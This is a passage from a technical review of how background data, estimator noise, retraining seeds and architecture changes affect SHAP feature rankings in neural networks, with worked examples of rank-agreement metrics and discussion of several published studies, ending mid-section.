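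Averaging probably reduces estimator noise in many studies, but it isn't needed to reconcile these two. The breast cancer dataset is small, and Hwang and colleagues also found that on small datasets retraining generally mattered more than estimator noise, even for single predictions. Dataset size therefore explains the apparent conflict at least as well as averaging does. Comparing single-patient and global importance from the same runs on a large dataset would show how much difference averaging makes. Until then, a group with tens of thousands of samples should not assume from the breast cancer result that its estimator noise is negligible.

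### Choosing the size of the background

Because a SHAP value is an average over background rows, its standard error under random sampling is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of rows. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many rows. In the intensive-care experiment, the variance of the absolute SHAP values, summed over all measurements, fell about thirteenfold when the number of background rows rose from 100 to 1,000, somewhat more than the tenfold drop expected from this rule.

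Rankings improve less predictably, because the effect depends on how close the features are in importance. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that the top three features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background rows and in 19% with 1,600. On some datasets, an intermediate increase in background rows brought no improvement.

Using the whole training set removes the random draw. Disagreement between runs then rounded to zero on Diabetes, where KernelSHAP could also evaluate every coalition. On German Credit, the top three features still differed in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons for the neural models. KernelSHAP still sampled only a small fraction of the coalitions there, so the remaining remedy was to sample more of them.

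Yuan and colleagues recommend using as many background rows as computing resources allow. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows, so a trial with 100 predicts the time needed for any larger number. A more useful stopping rule compares the noise with the differences in importance that matter to the study. If a study will test the top 20 proteins in the laboratory, the background is large enough when redrawing it no longer changes which proteins are in the top 20. If no feasible size achieves that, the study can report which proteins make the top 20 in only some draws.

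After this test, the analyst should save one background and use it for every retrained network. Saving a small background at the start would make the results repeatable but not representative, because the ranking would still depend on which 100 patients were in the first draw.

Observational SHAP values also have to be estimated, so switching to them does not avoid estimation noise. On the Diabetes dataset, Hwang and colleagues compared repeated estimates of each kind for the same networks. The top three features matched in 83.9% of comparisons for observational values and 77.0% for interventional values. The two estimators had different settings, so the difference may not be due to how the values are defined at all.

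### Choosing which rows it contains

The background also determines what the explanation compares each patient with. Rows from the whole training set give a comparison with the average prediction for the study population. Rows from healthy volunteers only would give a comparison with the average prediction for healthy people, which could correctly produce a different ranking. The analyst should choose between these backgrounds before measuring noise, because the difference between their rankings reflects a different comparison, not noise.

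To save computation, some analysts use K-means cluster centres as the SHAP background instead of the full training set. Hwang and colleagues found that this made explanations far steadier from run to run. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, these explanations often differed from those produced with the full training set. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons with K-means centres, but in only 6% with random rows. The neural models showed a similar pattern, but their results are harder to interpret because the network's reconstructed output sometimes differed between the runs compared.

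The reason is that a nonlinear model's prediction for an average patient is not the average of its predictions for all patients. Take $f = x_1^2 + x_2$, the row $(1, 0.5)$, and the background rows $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. The average of $x_1^2$ over the background is 2/3, so

$$\phi_1 = 1 - \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.33, \qquad \phi_2 = 0.5.$$

Replacing the three rows with their centre, $(0,0)$, gives $\phi_1 = 1$ and $\phi_2 = 0.5$. This reverses the ranking, and repeating the calculation gives exactly the same values. They correctly explain how the prediction differs from the prediction at the centre, but a reader who wanted a comparison with the average prediction would rank the wrong feature first.

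Other methods keep real rows. One draws equal numbers from five bands of predicted risk. Another, Compress Then Explain, selects rows whose joint distribution resembles that of the full data. With FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, Compress Then Explain cut the rate of change in the top-ranked feature from 42.9% to 32.0%, but the rate rose slightly on German Credit and Diabetes. Random rows are a reasonable default, and any substitute needs checking for repeatable results and for agreement with results from the full training set on a sample of patients.

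### When the calculation repeats exactly

DeepSHAP does not sample coalitions, and its backward pass is deterministic, so repeated runs with the same network and background give identical values. Its estimator noise comes only from redrawing the background, as Yuan and colleagues did.

Approximation error can remain even when the spread is zero. For the single unit in the earlier example, which outputs $2x_1 + x_2 - 2$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise, every repetition would give $x_1$ and $x_2$ the values 0.67 and 0.33 instead of the correct 0.5 each.

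This error can also look like variation from retraining. Suppose a second network outputs $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. On the four rows used to compute SHAP values in this example, $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, both networks output 0, 0, 0 and 1, so their exact SHAP values are identical. In the second network, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is one half and DeepSHAP assigns 0.5 to each feature. An analyst comparing the DeepSHAP values would see $x_1$ lead in one network and tie in the other, and might conclude that the networks use the features differently.

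Researchers using DeepSHAP can check for approximation error by recalculating the values for a few dozen patients with KernelSHAP, using the same background and as many coalitions as computing time allows. For a model with about ten features, they can calculate the exact values. If two networks disagree under DeepSHAP but agree under the more accurate calculation, the disagreement came from the approximation.

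## Retraining with new random seeds and measuring the change

Once the SHAP calculation gives consistent results on one network, the analyst can retrain it with new seeds and measure how much the ranking changes. This measures the effect of the seed only if everything else stays the same.

1. Split the data once into training, validation and test rows, and save the split. Settle the architecture, batch size, learning rate and stopping rule beforehand.
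2. Save the background dataset, the rows to explain and the explainer seed.
3. Train the network many times, changing only the training seed.
4. Measure every network's error on the same held-out rows, and keep those within a preset tolerance of the best.
5. Rank the features by global importance in each remaining network, and compare every pair of rankings. Twenty networks give 190 pairs.

Published comparisons often skip some of these steps. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* drew a new data split for every seed, so the training rows, the background and the explained shipments changed along with the network. The overlap of 0.38 between its MLPs' top-five lists therefore overstates the effect of the seed alone by an unknown amount, as does the 87% of feature pairs that Caraker and colleagues found unstable on breast cancer data.

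The freight comparison also included all 20 networks, regardless of accuracy. Its smallest MLP, with two hidden units, had a mean accuracy of 83.3% and a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, because training occasionally ended in a poor solution. The comparison may well therefore include unusual rankings from networks that failed to learn and that nobody would have published.

The tolerance in step 4 can remove more networks than expected. In the spoken-letter experiment by Apicella and colleagues, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 points when the initial weights changed. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 such networks is about 4 points above the mean. A tolerance of one point would then keep about three networks, and a tolerance of three points about 26. A study should report how many networks it trained and how many it kept. If it also reports test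 accuracy, it should select networks on the validation rows, because selecting on the test rows makes the reported accuracy too high.

Setting one seed may not control every random choice. Apicella and colleagues recommend recording the seeds for initial weights, batch order and dropout separately, along with the software and hardware. Training twice with identical seeds is a quick check. If the two networks differ, some source of randomness remains uncontrolled.

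### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Suppose three runs rank five features as follows.

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's correlation uses the distance that each feature moves. If $\delta_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s ranks in two runs and there are $d$ features without ties, then

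$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j \delta_j^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

Between runs 1 and 3, B moves two places and C and D move one each. The squares of these moves add up to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/120 = 0.7$. Because the moves are squared, one feature that moves ten places lowers the correlation as much as 100 features that move one place each.

Kendall's correlation counts pairs of features instead. With $C$ pairs in the same order in both runs and $D$ pairs in opposite orders,

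$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{d(d-1)/2}.$$

Runs 1 and 3 rank two pairs of features in opposite orders (B and C, B and D) and the other eight pairs in the same order, so $\tau = (8-2)/10 = 0.6$. A value of 0.6 means that the two runs rank one pair in five in opposite orders.

Both measures treat a swap at the bottom of the list like a swap at the top. Weighted Kendall correlation gives more weight to pairs near the top. A common choice of weight for features $i$ and $j$, with ranks $r_i$ and $r_j$, is

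$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{r_i} + \frac{1}{r_j}, \qquad \tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the two runs order the pair the same way and −1 if they do not. The ranks differ between the runs, so the usual practice is to calculate $\tau_w$ once with each run's ranks and average the two results.

Top-$k$ overlap is the number of features that appear in both top-$k$ lists, regardless of order, divided by $k$. The top two features are A and B in run 1 and A and C in run 3, so the overlap is 1/2.

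| Runs compared | Spearman | Kendall | Weighted Kendall | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 1/2 |

Which two runs are most alike depends on the measure. Runs 1 and 2 differ only in the order of A and B, so they are the closest pair by Spearman, Kendall and top-2 overlap. Runs 1 and 3 are marginally closer by weighted Kendall because they rank the same feature first. The difference between runs 1 and 2 wouldn't matter to a laboratory that can test two proteins, since it would test the same two either way, but it would change the main finding of a paper that names a single most important protein.

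The freight comparison's 0.38 is a Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists, not by $k$. Two top-2 lists with an overlap of 1/2 have a Jaccard index of 1/3, and an index of 0.38 for top-five lists corresponds to an overlap of roughly 0.55, so the two measures should not appear side by side in a table.

### Long lists of unimportant features

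Take 100 features, and suppose that after retraining the features ranked 1 to 5 exchange places with those ranked 6 to 10, while the other 90 stay where they were. The two top-five lists have nothing in common. Yet only ten features have moved, by five places each, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 250}{100 \times 9{,}999} = 0.998.$$

Kendall's correlation is 0.99 because only 25 of the 4,950 pairs changed order, and weighted Kendall is still 0.94. Both would be even closer to 1 with thousands of genes. A high correlation over the whole list is therefore weak evidence that a short list of candidates would stay the same after retraining.

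The tail can also make the correlation misleadingly low. If 90 features have almost no importance, tiny differences determine their order, and retraining may shuffle them at random. In the freight comparison, logistic regression had the highest average Spearman correlation across seeds, 0.917 over all 47 features, while two kinds of tree ensemble averaged 0.76 to 0.79. But the tree ensembles had the steadiest top-five lists, with Jaccard values of 0.76 and 0.80, and their low correlations came from noise among features that hardly mattered.

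The best measure matches the decision the ranking will inform. For a study that will test 20 proteins, that is the top-20 overlap, ideally reported with the fraction of networks in which each protein makes the list. In the small example, A is in the top two in all three runs, B in two and C in one. Overlap counts a protein that slips from 20th to 21st as a complete loss, so using several values of $k$ is better than using one. Two random rankings of $d$ features share, on average, a fraction $k/d$ of their top $k$ by chance, which is 2% for the top 20 of 1,000 proteins but 50% for the top 20 of 40.

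### How often two features change places

To find features whose ranks are uncertain, the analyst can count how often retraining reverses the order of two features, since an average over the whole list does not identify them.

Let $p$ be the chance that a newly trained network reverses the average order of the two features. Two independently trained networks disagree when exactly one of them has the reversed order, and the chance of that is

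$$2p(1-p).$$

The flip rate estimates the proportion of pairs of networks that disagree on the order of two features. If a proportion $p$ of networks reverses the order, the expected flip rate is $2p(1-p)$. This is 18% when $p$ is 10%, 37.5% when $p$ is 25%, and 50% when $p$ is 50%.

Caraker and colleagues use "flip rate" for both. When they derive a rate for boosted trees, they calculate the chance that two models disagree. When they set up a test for unstable pairs, they use

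$$p = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the average gap between the two features' importance, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap across models, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap equals one standard deviation, $p$ is 16% but two models disagree 27% of the time. A threshold of 10% is almost twice as strict under one definition as under the other, so a study has to state which it uses.

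The normal formula is convenient but can be far off. For pairs of correlated features in tree models whose gap was under half a standard deviation, it predicted an average reversal rate of 40%, while the observed average was 18%. Importance scores from deep networks may also have occasional extreme values, which the formula does not allow for. Counting reversals across retrained models avoids assuming that the scores are normally distributed.

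If $m$ of $M$ networks have the less common order, the flip rate is

$$\frac{2m(M-m)}{M(M-1)}.$$

For A and B in the example, one run of three has the less common order, so the flip rate is 2/3. Putting $p = 1/3$ into $2p(1-p)$ gives only 4/9. That formula describes two newly trained networks, while the flip rate here is based only on pairs of different networks among the three already trained. The difference is large for three runs and small for 20.

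Kendall's correlation, averaged over all pairs of runs, equals one minus twice the average flip rate. In the example, the average flip rate is 0.2, so the average correlation is 0.6. Three pairs of features, B with each of A, C and D, have a flip rate of 2/3 each, and the other seven pairs never change order. The average correlation alone doesn't show that every flip involves B.

### Separating initial weights, batch order and dropout

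To compare three sources of randomness in training, Apicella and colleagues trained four pools of 100 networks for each combination of dataset and batch size. One pool varied only the initial weights, one only the batch order, one only the dropout pattern, and the fourth varied all three. With five datasets and four batch sizes, they trained 8,000 networks in total.

Three datasets were tables: acoustic measurements of spoken letters (617 features), handwritten digits reduced to an 8 × 8 grid (64 features), and artificial waveforms (21 features). For these, the team used MLPs with two hidden layers of 256 units. The other two contained pictures of clothing and of everyday objects, and for these the team used ResNet-20, a 20-layer network that scans an image for local patterns.

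Instead of SHAP, the experiment used four other attribution methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion (which hides part of the input and records how the output changes) and layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes shares of the output backwards through the network). For each test row, Apicella and colleagues took pairs of near-optimal networks that predicted the same class and calculated the overlap between their top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of inputs. Differences in the predicted class therefore cannot explain the disagreements they found.

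On the tabular datasets, overlap was generally lowest when the initial weights changed, and similarly low when everything changed at once. It was higher when only the batch order or the dropout pattern changed. All four methods showed this trend, and the few exceptions were between pools with nearly equal overlap. The overlap values appear only as plotted points with wide error bars, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

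Initial weights also had the largest effect on accuracy. For spoken letters, with the smallest batches, the standard deviation was 1.6 points when the weights varied, 1.2 when the batch order varied and 0.9 when dropout varied. Fewer of the networks with different initial weights came close to the best accuracy in their pool, but the important inputs varied more among those that did. The number of near-optimal networks is therefore a poor measure of how much their explanations differ. Tightening the accuracy tolerance would have done little to reduce these differences, at least on the images, where the overlap hardly changed between the strictest tolerance and the loosest.

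The differences between the pools were weaker on images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that networks of this type may learn similar visual patterns from any starting point. However, they used different architectures for images and tables, so they cannot tell whether the data or the architecture is responsible. They also suggest that chance agreement is more likely on images, where the top 10% contains about 307 inputs. This is doubtful because two random rankings share, on average, 10% of the inputs in their top 10%, however many inputs there are. More inputs only make the overlap vary less around that average.

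The experiment does not establish that SHAP rankings follow the same pattern on tabular data, though this is reasonable to expect. It compared attributions for single rows, and averaging over many rows may remove some of the differences. The networks in the batch-order and dropout pools also all started from the same initial weights, and networks with different initial weights might have been more sensitive to batch order or dropout. It is safer to vary all the random choices together when studying ranking stability, because a study that fixes the initial weights and changes only the batch order will probably report more stability than retraining with new initial weights would show.

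### Early tests of SHAP on images

Tests of SHAP itself go back at least to 2022, when Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained networks that recognised handwritten digits or detected fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. They kept the data split fixed and changed the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate. For the X-ray task, they used 77,483 images and adapted a pretrained DenseNet-121, a large image classifier.

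They measured agreement with a logistic regression rather than a rank correlation. They calculated SHAP values for the same images from two networks and trained the regression to tell which network each set of values came from. If the regression is right a fraction $a$ of the time, the separability of the two networks is $2|a - 0.5|$. Consistency is one minus the average separability, so it is 1 when the regression does no better than chance and 0 when it is always right.

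| Model | Data | Accuracy | SHAP consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Digits | 98.1% | 0.07 |
| Convolutional network | Digits | 99.0% | 0.07 |
| ResNet18 | Digits | 99.4% | 0 |
| Support vector machine | Digits | 94.1% | 0.94 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 |

A consistency of 0.33 means that the regression identified the right network about 83% of the time. SHAP values differed between X-ray networks in the lungs and heart, and also in the background of the image, where there is nothing to diagnose. Combining three X-ray networks by vote raised the consistency only to 0.34. The support vector machine, a classifier whose training has a single best solution, gave nearly the same SHAP values every time, but it was the least accurate model on the digits.

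These low scores show that retraining changed the SHAP values in a recognisable way, but not that the rankings were random or how much the order of the features changed. Suppose one network always gives feature A a SHAP value of 1.00, another always gives it 1.01, and both give feature B 0.50. A classifier can separate the two networks perfectly, so their consistency is 0, but their rankings are identical. With digit images, a small systematic difference in the SHAP values of any of the 784 pixels is enough to separate the networks.

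Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), used a measure that does reflect the size of the changes. They trained 30 networks of each of three architectures, on two sets of photographs with ten classes each. For every image they averaged the attribution maps of the 30 networks and calculated the standard deviation at each pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the overall size of the average map, $\mu$, divided by the overall size of the standard deviations, $\sigma$:

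$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma \rVert_2}.$$

SHAP had the lowest ratio of the eight methods, between 0.25 and 0.42, in all six combinations of architecture and dataset. DeepLIFT, which DeepSHAP builds on, had ratios between 0.45 and 0.98. Only GradCAM, which works with coarse regions instead of single pixels, had ratios above 1.

At a ratio of 0.25, the variation between networks is four times as large as the part they share. The ratio also gives a rough idea of how alike two individual maps are. If the networks vary independently around the average map, the expected similarity of two maps is about

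$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1 + \mathrm{SNR}^2},$$

on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. For SHAP this comes to between 0.06 and 0.15. The networks were similarly accurate all the same. For example, 30 copies of ResNet18 classified between 87.4% and 89.1% of validation images correctly.

Woerl and colleagues argue that the low ratio does not make SHAP a bad method, because a method that closely reflects each network should also reflect the differences between networks. Some of the variation may instead be estimator noise, which can be severe when SHAP divides credit among tens of thousands of pixels. The published ratios do not separate this noise from real differences between networks.

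They did separate initial weights from other sources of randomness, but for plain gradients, not SHAP. With ResNet18, the ratio was 0.69 when the initial weights varied and 0.83 when every network started from the same ones. If the average map was equally strong in both cases, fixing the initial weights removed about 30% of the noise variance, and the rest came from random choices during training. This fits Apicella and colleagues' finding that initial weights played a weaker role on images.

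Results for pixels are a poor guide to a ranking of proteins. A protein's global importance is an average over all patients, and the protein means the same thing in each of them. Averaging a pixel's importance over images would be of little use, because a dog can appear anywhere in a photograph and so the pixel has no fixed meaning.

### A tabular network with a steadier ranking

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, found much better agreement between seeds using an MLP. They collected data on 5,396 matches from five top European leagues and predicted the goal difference from 17 counts of events such as shots, passes and tackles. They trained the MLP with five seeds and used DeepExplainer to rank the counts by global importance. The networks were almost equally accurate, with an average error of 1.180 goals and a standard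 deviation of 0.009 across seeds.

On held-out matches from the same leagues, the mean Spearman correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.909. Though high, this corresponds to a typical shift of about two places per feature in a ranking of 17. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.990 on the same data, a typical shift of less than one place.

Tsai and colleagues then used the same networks, without further training, to explain 17 matches played by a Taiwanese university team. The MLPs' mean correlation fell to 0.231, with individual pairs of networks ranging from about 0 to 0.485. The typical shift was now about six places, compared with about seven expected for random rankings. The random forest's correlation stayed at 0.988.

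Each network used the same weights and background rows for both sets of matches, so the drop came entirely from the change in the rows being explained. Tsai and colleagues interpret it as a sign that university football has no stable order of what matters. The random forest's steadiness counts against this interpretation, because an unstable order in the matches themselves should have affected both kinds of model. A simpler explanation is that the university matches were unlike the training data. Training does little to make the networks agree on such rows, while a decision tree's output stops changing once a value passes the tree's last threshold. The sample size may also have contributed, since averaging over 17 matches hides fewer differences than averaging over about 540.

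Networks whose SHAP rankings agree on test rows from one hospital may disagree on patients from another. The stability check should therefore use rows from the population to which the ranking will apply.

Each seed also drew a new background sample, so estimator noise may have lowered the 0.909 correlation somewhat. The five networks give only ten pairs, and one unusual network would affect four of them. Still, the result shows that a deep network's SHAP ranking can be fairly steady when there are few features, thousands of samples and networks of nearly equal accuracy. Most molecular datasets have many more features and far fewer samples, as do the influenza data on which Claborne and colleagues varied initial weights and dropout.

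### How many networks to train

To check whether 100 networks were enough, Apicella and colleagues drew smaller groups from each pool, 500 times for each setting, and calculated the fraction of each group that was near-optimal. The middle columns below show how much that fraction varied between draws and how far it typically was from the value for the full pool. These columns describe the size of the near-optimal set, not the stability of explanations. For rankings, the last column gives the largest chance of reversal, $p$, that is still plausible at 95% confidence if a pair of features keeps the same order in every network.

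| Networks | Median standard deviation of the near-optimal fraction | Median distance from the full-pool value | Largest plausible $p$ after no reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.143 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.074 | 0.082 | 14% |
| 30 | 0.062 | 0.054 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 3.0% |

A tolerance measured from the best network is also more lenient in a small pool, because the best of ten networks is usually less accurate than the best of 100. This probably explains why the estimates from ten networks were further from the full-pool value than their spread would suggest. Apicella and colleagues advise choosing the number of networks based on the smallest effect that a study needs to detect, and do not recommend 100 as a general rule.

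The last column comes from solving $(1-p)^M = 0.05$ for $M$ networks. Even if five networks all agree on the order of a pair, the share of networks that reverse it, $p$, could still be as high as 45%, so five runs cannot establish that an order is stable. They are better at detecting an unstable order. Five networks will include both orders 91% of the time if 40% of networks reverse the pair, but only 41% of the time if 10% do.

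Even with 20 networks, many moderately unstable feature pairs go undetected. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 datasets and looked for pairs that more than 10% of the models ranked in the less common order. A pair with a true rate of exactly 10% exceeds that threshold only 32% of the time. About 12 of 100 such pairs would show no reversal in 20 networks and so would look perfectly stable by chance.

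Caraker and colleagues propose a test that needs less computation, using five models. It divides the average gap between two features by its standard error, and treats their order as stable if the result is at least 1.96. That cut-off is too low for five models, for which the usual $t$ distribution requires 2.78. A pair can also pass the test and still reverse often. By their own formula, a pair that just reaches 1.96 with five models has a reversal chance of $\Phi(-1.96/\sqrt{5})$, or 19%. With 25 models the figure is 35%, because a larger sample can establish a smaller average gap. The test can show which feature is more important on average, but not how often a single network gets that order wrong, which is what matters for a paper based on one network.

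A practical plan is to start with five networks. If the leading features change places among them, the ranking is unstable, and more runs will only measure the instability more precisely. If they do not, 20 to 30 networks can show whether reversals are uncommon, but claiming that fewer than 5% of networks would reverse a given pair of features needs 59 networks with no reversals. Uncertainty calculations should use the number of networks, not the number of pairs of networks, because the 190 comparisons among 20 networks reuse the same networks and so are not independent. Resampling whole networks and recalculating the agreement each time, without comparing a network to its own copy, gives a more realistic interval.

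## Changing the architecture and comparing rankings

If a network with two hidden layers and another with three give different protein rankings, the extra layer may not be the cause, because two copies of the same network trained with different seeds would also give different rankings. The difference can be attributed to architecture only if rankings differ more between architectures than between seeds within one architecture. Testing this requires training each architecture several times with different seeds.

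The flip rate shows how much of the disagreement comes from seeds. Let $a$ be the share of networks with architecture A that rank protein X above protein Y, and $b$ the share with architecture B. Two networks of architecture A disagree about the pair with probability $2a(1-a)$, and two of architecture B with probability $2b(1-b)$. One network of each kind disagrees with probability $a(1-b)+b(1-a)$. Subtracting the average of the two within-architecture rates leaves

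$$a(1-b)+b(1-a)-\bigl[a(1-a)+b(1-b)\bigr]=(a-b)^2.$$

If $a$ is 80% and $b$ is 60%, networks of different architectures disagree 44% of the time and networks of the same architecture disagree 40% of the time on average, so changing the architecture adds only four percentage points. If $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 10%, the rates are 82% for different architectures and 18% for the same architecture, so the architecture clearly matters.

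Some difference between the two rates will appear by chance, so the analyst needs a test.

1. Train the same number of networks for each architecture on the same data split, each with its own seed.
2. Compare every pair of networks using the measure that suits the study, such as top-20 overlap. Average the pairs within architectures and the pairs between them, and take the difference.
3. Shuffle the architecture labels among the networks and recalculate the difference, many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

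With three networks per architecture, there are ten ways to divide the six networks into two groups of three, so the permutation test's p-value can't fall below 0.1. Four per architecture allow 35 divisions, and five allow 126. Ten per architecture is ample, giving 45 pairs of networks within each architecture and 100 between them. Using the same seeds for both architectures does not give them matching initial weights, because layers of different sizes need different numbers of random weights.

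Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used a design of this kind, though not with SHAP. They adapted six image networks to predict how authentic people judged AI-generated pictures to be, and trained ten variants of each. Within each architecture, they made pairwise comparisons of the ten attribution maps for an image. To compare architectures, they averaged each one's ten maps and correlated the averages. Maps were typically stable within the architectures that predicted authenticity itself and not just image quality, but agreement between those architectures was generally weak.

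Averaging maps across seeds before comparing architectures removes most of the seed noise. If two single maps from one architecture correlate at 0.5, two averages of ten such maps would correlate at about 0.91. Noise between the variants therefore can't explain the weak agreement between architectures. However, Re Depaolini and Hasson retrained only a small final part of each network and kept the large pretrained part frozen. They had just one pretrained copy of each architecture, so the differences between architectures may partly reflect the pretraining seed. To rule this out, repeated runs would have to retrain every part of the network being compared.

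### Which changes to try

The changes worth trying are ones that another competent analyst might have made, such as halving or doubling the width of the hidden layers, or adding or removing one layer. In a network that combines several kinds of data, the outputs of the branches could be averaged or joined end to end. It helps to change one thing at a time, but some changes tend to come together. Averaging requires every branch to have an output of the same size, so switching from averaging to joining often changes the width too.

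The networks have to match in accuracy because one that is too small to learn the pattern will rank proteins differently for that reason alone. The analyst should tune the learning rate and training length separately for each architecture, since settings that suit a narrow network may leave a wide one undertrained. The near-optimal set then includes every network, of any architecture, that performs within the tolerance of the best network overall.

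The SHAP calculation should also stay the same across architectures. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) applied both DeepExplainer and KernelSHAP to one recurrent network, and the two feature rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.49. If a study used DeepExplainer for one architecture and KernelSHAP for another, the change of explainer alone could produce a difference that large.

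The same SHAP method can be noisier for some networks than for others. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated KernelSHAP ten times on each of 100 small networks trained on breast cancer data. The average distance between repeated explanations of the same network was about 83,000 with 25 coalitions, the default in the software they used, and 0.21 with 125. The first figure is probably so large because 25 coalitions are too few to determine the SHAP values of 30 features. Across their datasets, the number of coalitions needed for stable values also differed between networks that were identical except for their initial weights. An architecture comparison should therefore use enough coalitions to give stable values for every network.

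### Resized layers in the influenza study

Claborne and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of SHAP rankings and layer sizes using molecular data. They used two datasets from experiments in which human lung cancer cells were infected with influenza. Each experiment had five samples per condition at each of six time points.

| | H1N1 dataset | H7N9 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | infected, uninfected | three virus variants, uninfected |
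| Samples after cleaning | 60 | 115 |
| Proteins | 2,146 | 2,522 |
| Lipids | 241 | 251 |
| Metabolites | 120 | 76 |

Claborne and colleagues used a simplified version of a published network, DeepIMV. Their network has a separate branch for each data type, with two hidden layers per branch. It averages the branch outputs or joins them end to end, then passes the result through one more hidden layer to make a prediction. In predicting one-year mortality in cancer patients, the simplified network had an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the original. The team calculated SHAP values with DeepExplainer and ranked molecules by global importance.

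Data types differ greatly in their number of inputs, and each branch compresses its inputs into a few dozen or a few hundred numbers. Claborne and colleagues tested whether a large number of inputs pushes the real features of a data type down the ranking, and whether resizing the layers could correct this. They took the metabolites and proteins from the H1N1 dataset and added up to 4,000 columns of random noise to the metabolites, with means and variances similar to those of real metabolites. The published paper gives 40,000 columns in one place, but its list of layer sizes stops at 4,000.

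In the fixed scheme, the layers kept their original sizes. In the adjusted scheme, the metabolite branch grew and the protein branch shrank as noise was added. The table gives the number of units in each hidden layer when the protein branch started with 128.

| Noise features | Metabolite branch | Protein branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 128 |
| 100 | 86 | 94 |
| 500 | 145 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 195 | 41 |
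| 2,500 | 299 | 27 |
| 4,000 | 375 | 21 |

They repeated the experiment with a protein branch that started with 512 units. In each of ten runs per setting, they trained two networks on the original data with different seeds and a third on the same data with added noise. The weighted Kendall correlation between the feature rankings of the first two networks shows the effect of the seed alone. The 2025 preprint of the study did not describe this comparison, so its readers could not tell how much of the change in ranking would have happened without noise.

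The correlation between the original ranking and the ranking with noise was generally high but fell steadily as noise was added. With 128 units, the adjusted scheme kept the ranking much steadier than the fixed one, but its accuracy on test data declined as noise increased, while the fixed networks stayed almost perfectly accurate. Claborne and colleagues suggest that the protein branch became too small to learn all the relationships in its data, which is plausible because it had 21 units for more than 2,000 proteins. The accuracy rule excludes these less accurate networks from the comparison, so their steadier ranking doesn't support the adjusted scheme.

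With 512 units the result reversed, and the fixed scheme gave the steadier ranking. Its correlation also fell less than that of the fixed network with 128 units, although both had metabolite branches of the same size. So the width of the protein branch changed how much the noise among the metabolites disturbed the ranking. Claborne and colleagues had hoped to find a rule for sizing the branches so that data types could be compared fairly, but this result rules out the simple rule they tried.

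They speculate that a smaller network is less able to exploit noise features by accident. That fits the results for the adjusted networks with 128 units, but not those for the fixed networks, where the wider protein branch's ranking was more stable. They repeated the noise experiment with the original DeepIMV network and again saw the correlation fall, so the decline does not depend on their simplifications.

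The experiment is less informative about how much rankings from two architectures differ on the same data. Every reported correlation compares a network trained with noise to one trained without it, and in the adjusted scheme the layer sizes change at the same time. None compares a 128-unit ranking with a 512-unit ranking of the original molecules. The results therefore show that layer sizes affect how well a ranking withstands irrelevant inputs, but not that resizing the layers alone changes the ranking more than a new seed would.

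### Molecules that move between runs

Claborne and colleagues plotted ranks from the same training runs for the eight metabolites with the best average rank and the eight with the worst, out of 351 molecules. The best eight were mostly near the top, but their ranks ranged from the top 1% to the middle of the list, or roughly from 3rd to 175th. The worst eight were mostly near the bottom. Some molecules that usually ranked very low occasionally ranked high, so a paper based on a run where one ranked high could have presented it as a leading candidate.

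Increasing the noise also lowered the ranks of the leading metabolites when metabolites were ranked together with another data type. When they were ranked only among themselves, the noise did not seem to affect how much their ranks varied. A combined list of proteins and metabolites may therefore partly reflect how many columns each data type has. Separate lists avoid this problem, but they don't show whether a given protein matters more than a given metabolite.

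Claborne and colleagues recommend training several networks and examining the full spread of a molecule's ranks across them, though ten runs can easily miss a rare drop in rank.

### Whether different lists work equally well

If several molecules carry the same information, different rankings might be equally useful. Claborne and colleagues tested this by training a random forest on the top 75%, 50%, 25% or 10% of molecules in each network's ranking. They used all three data types and varied the layer sizes and the way the branches join. The table shows the forests' average AUC. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from a forest that used every molecule.

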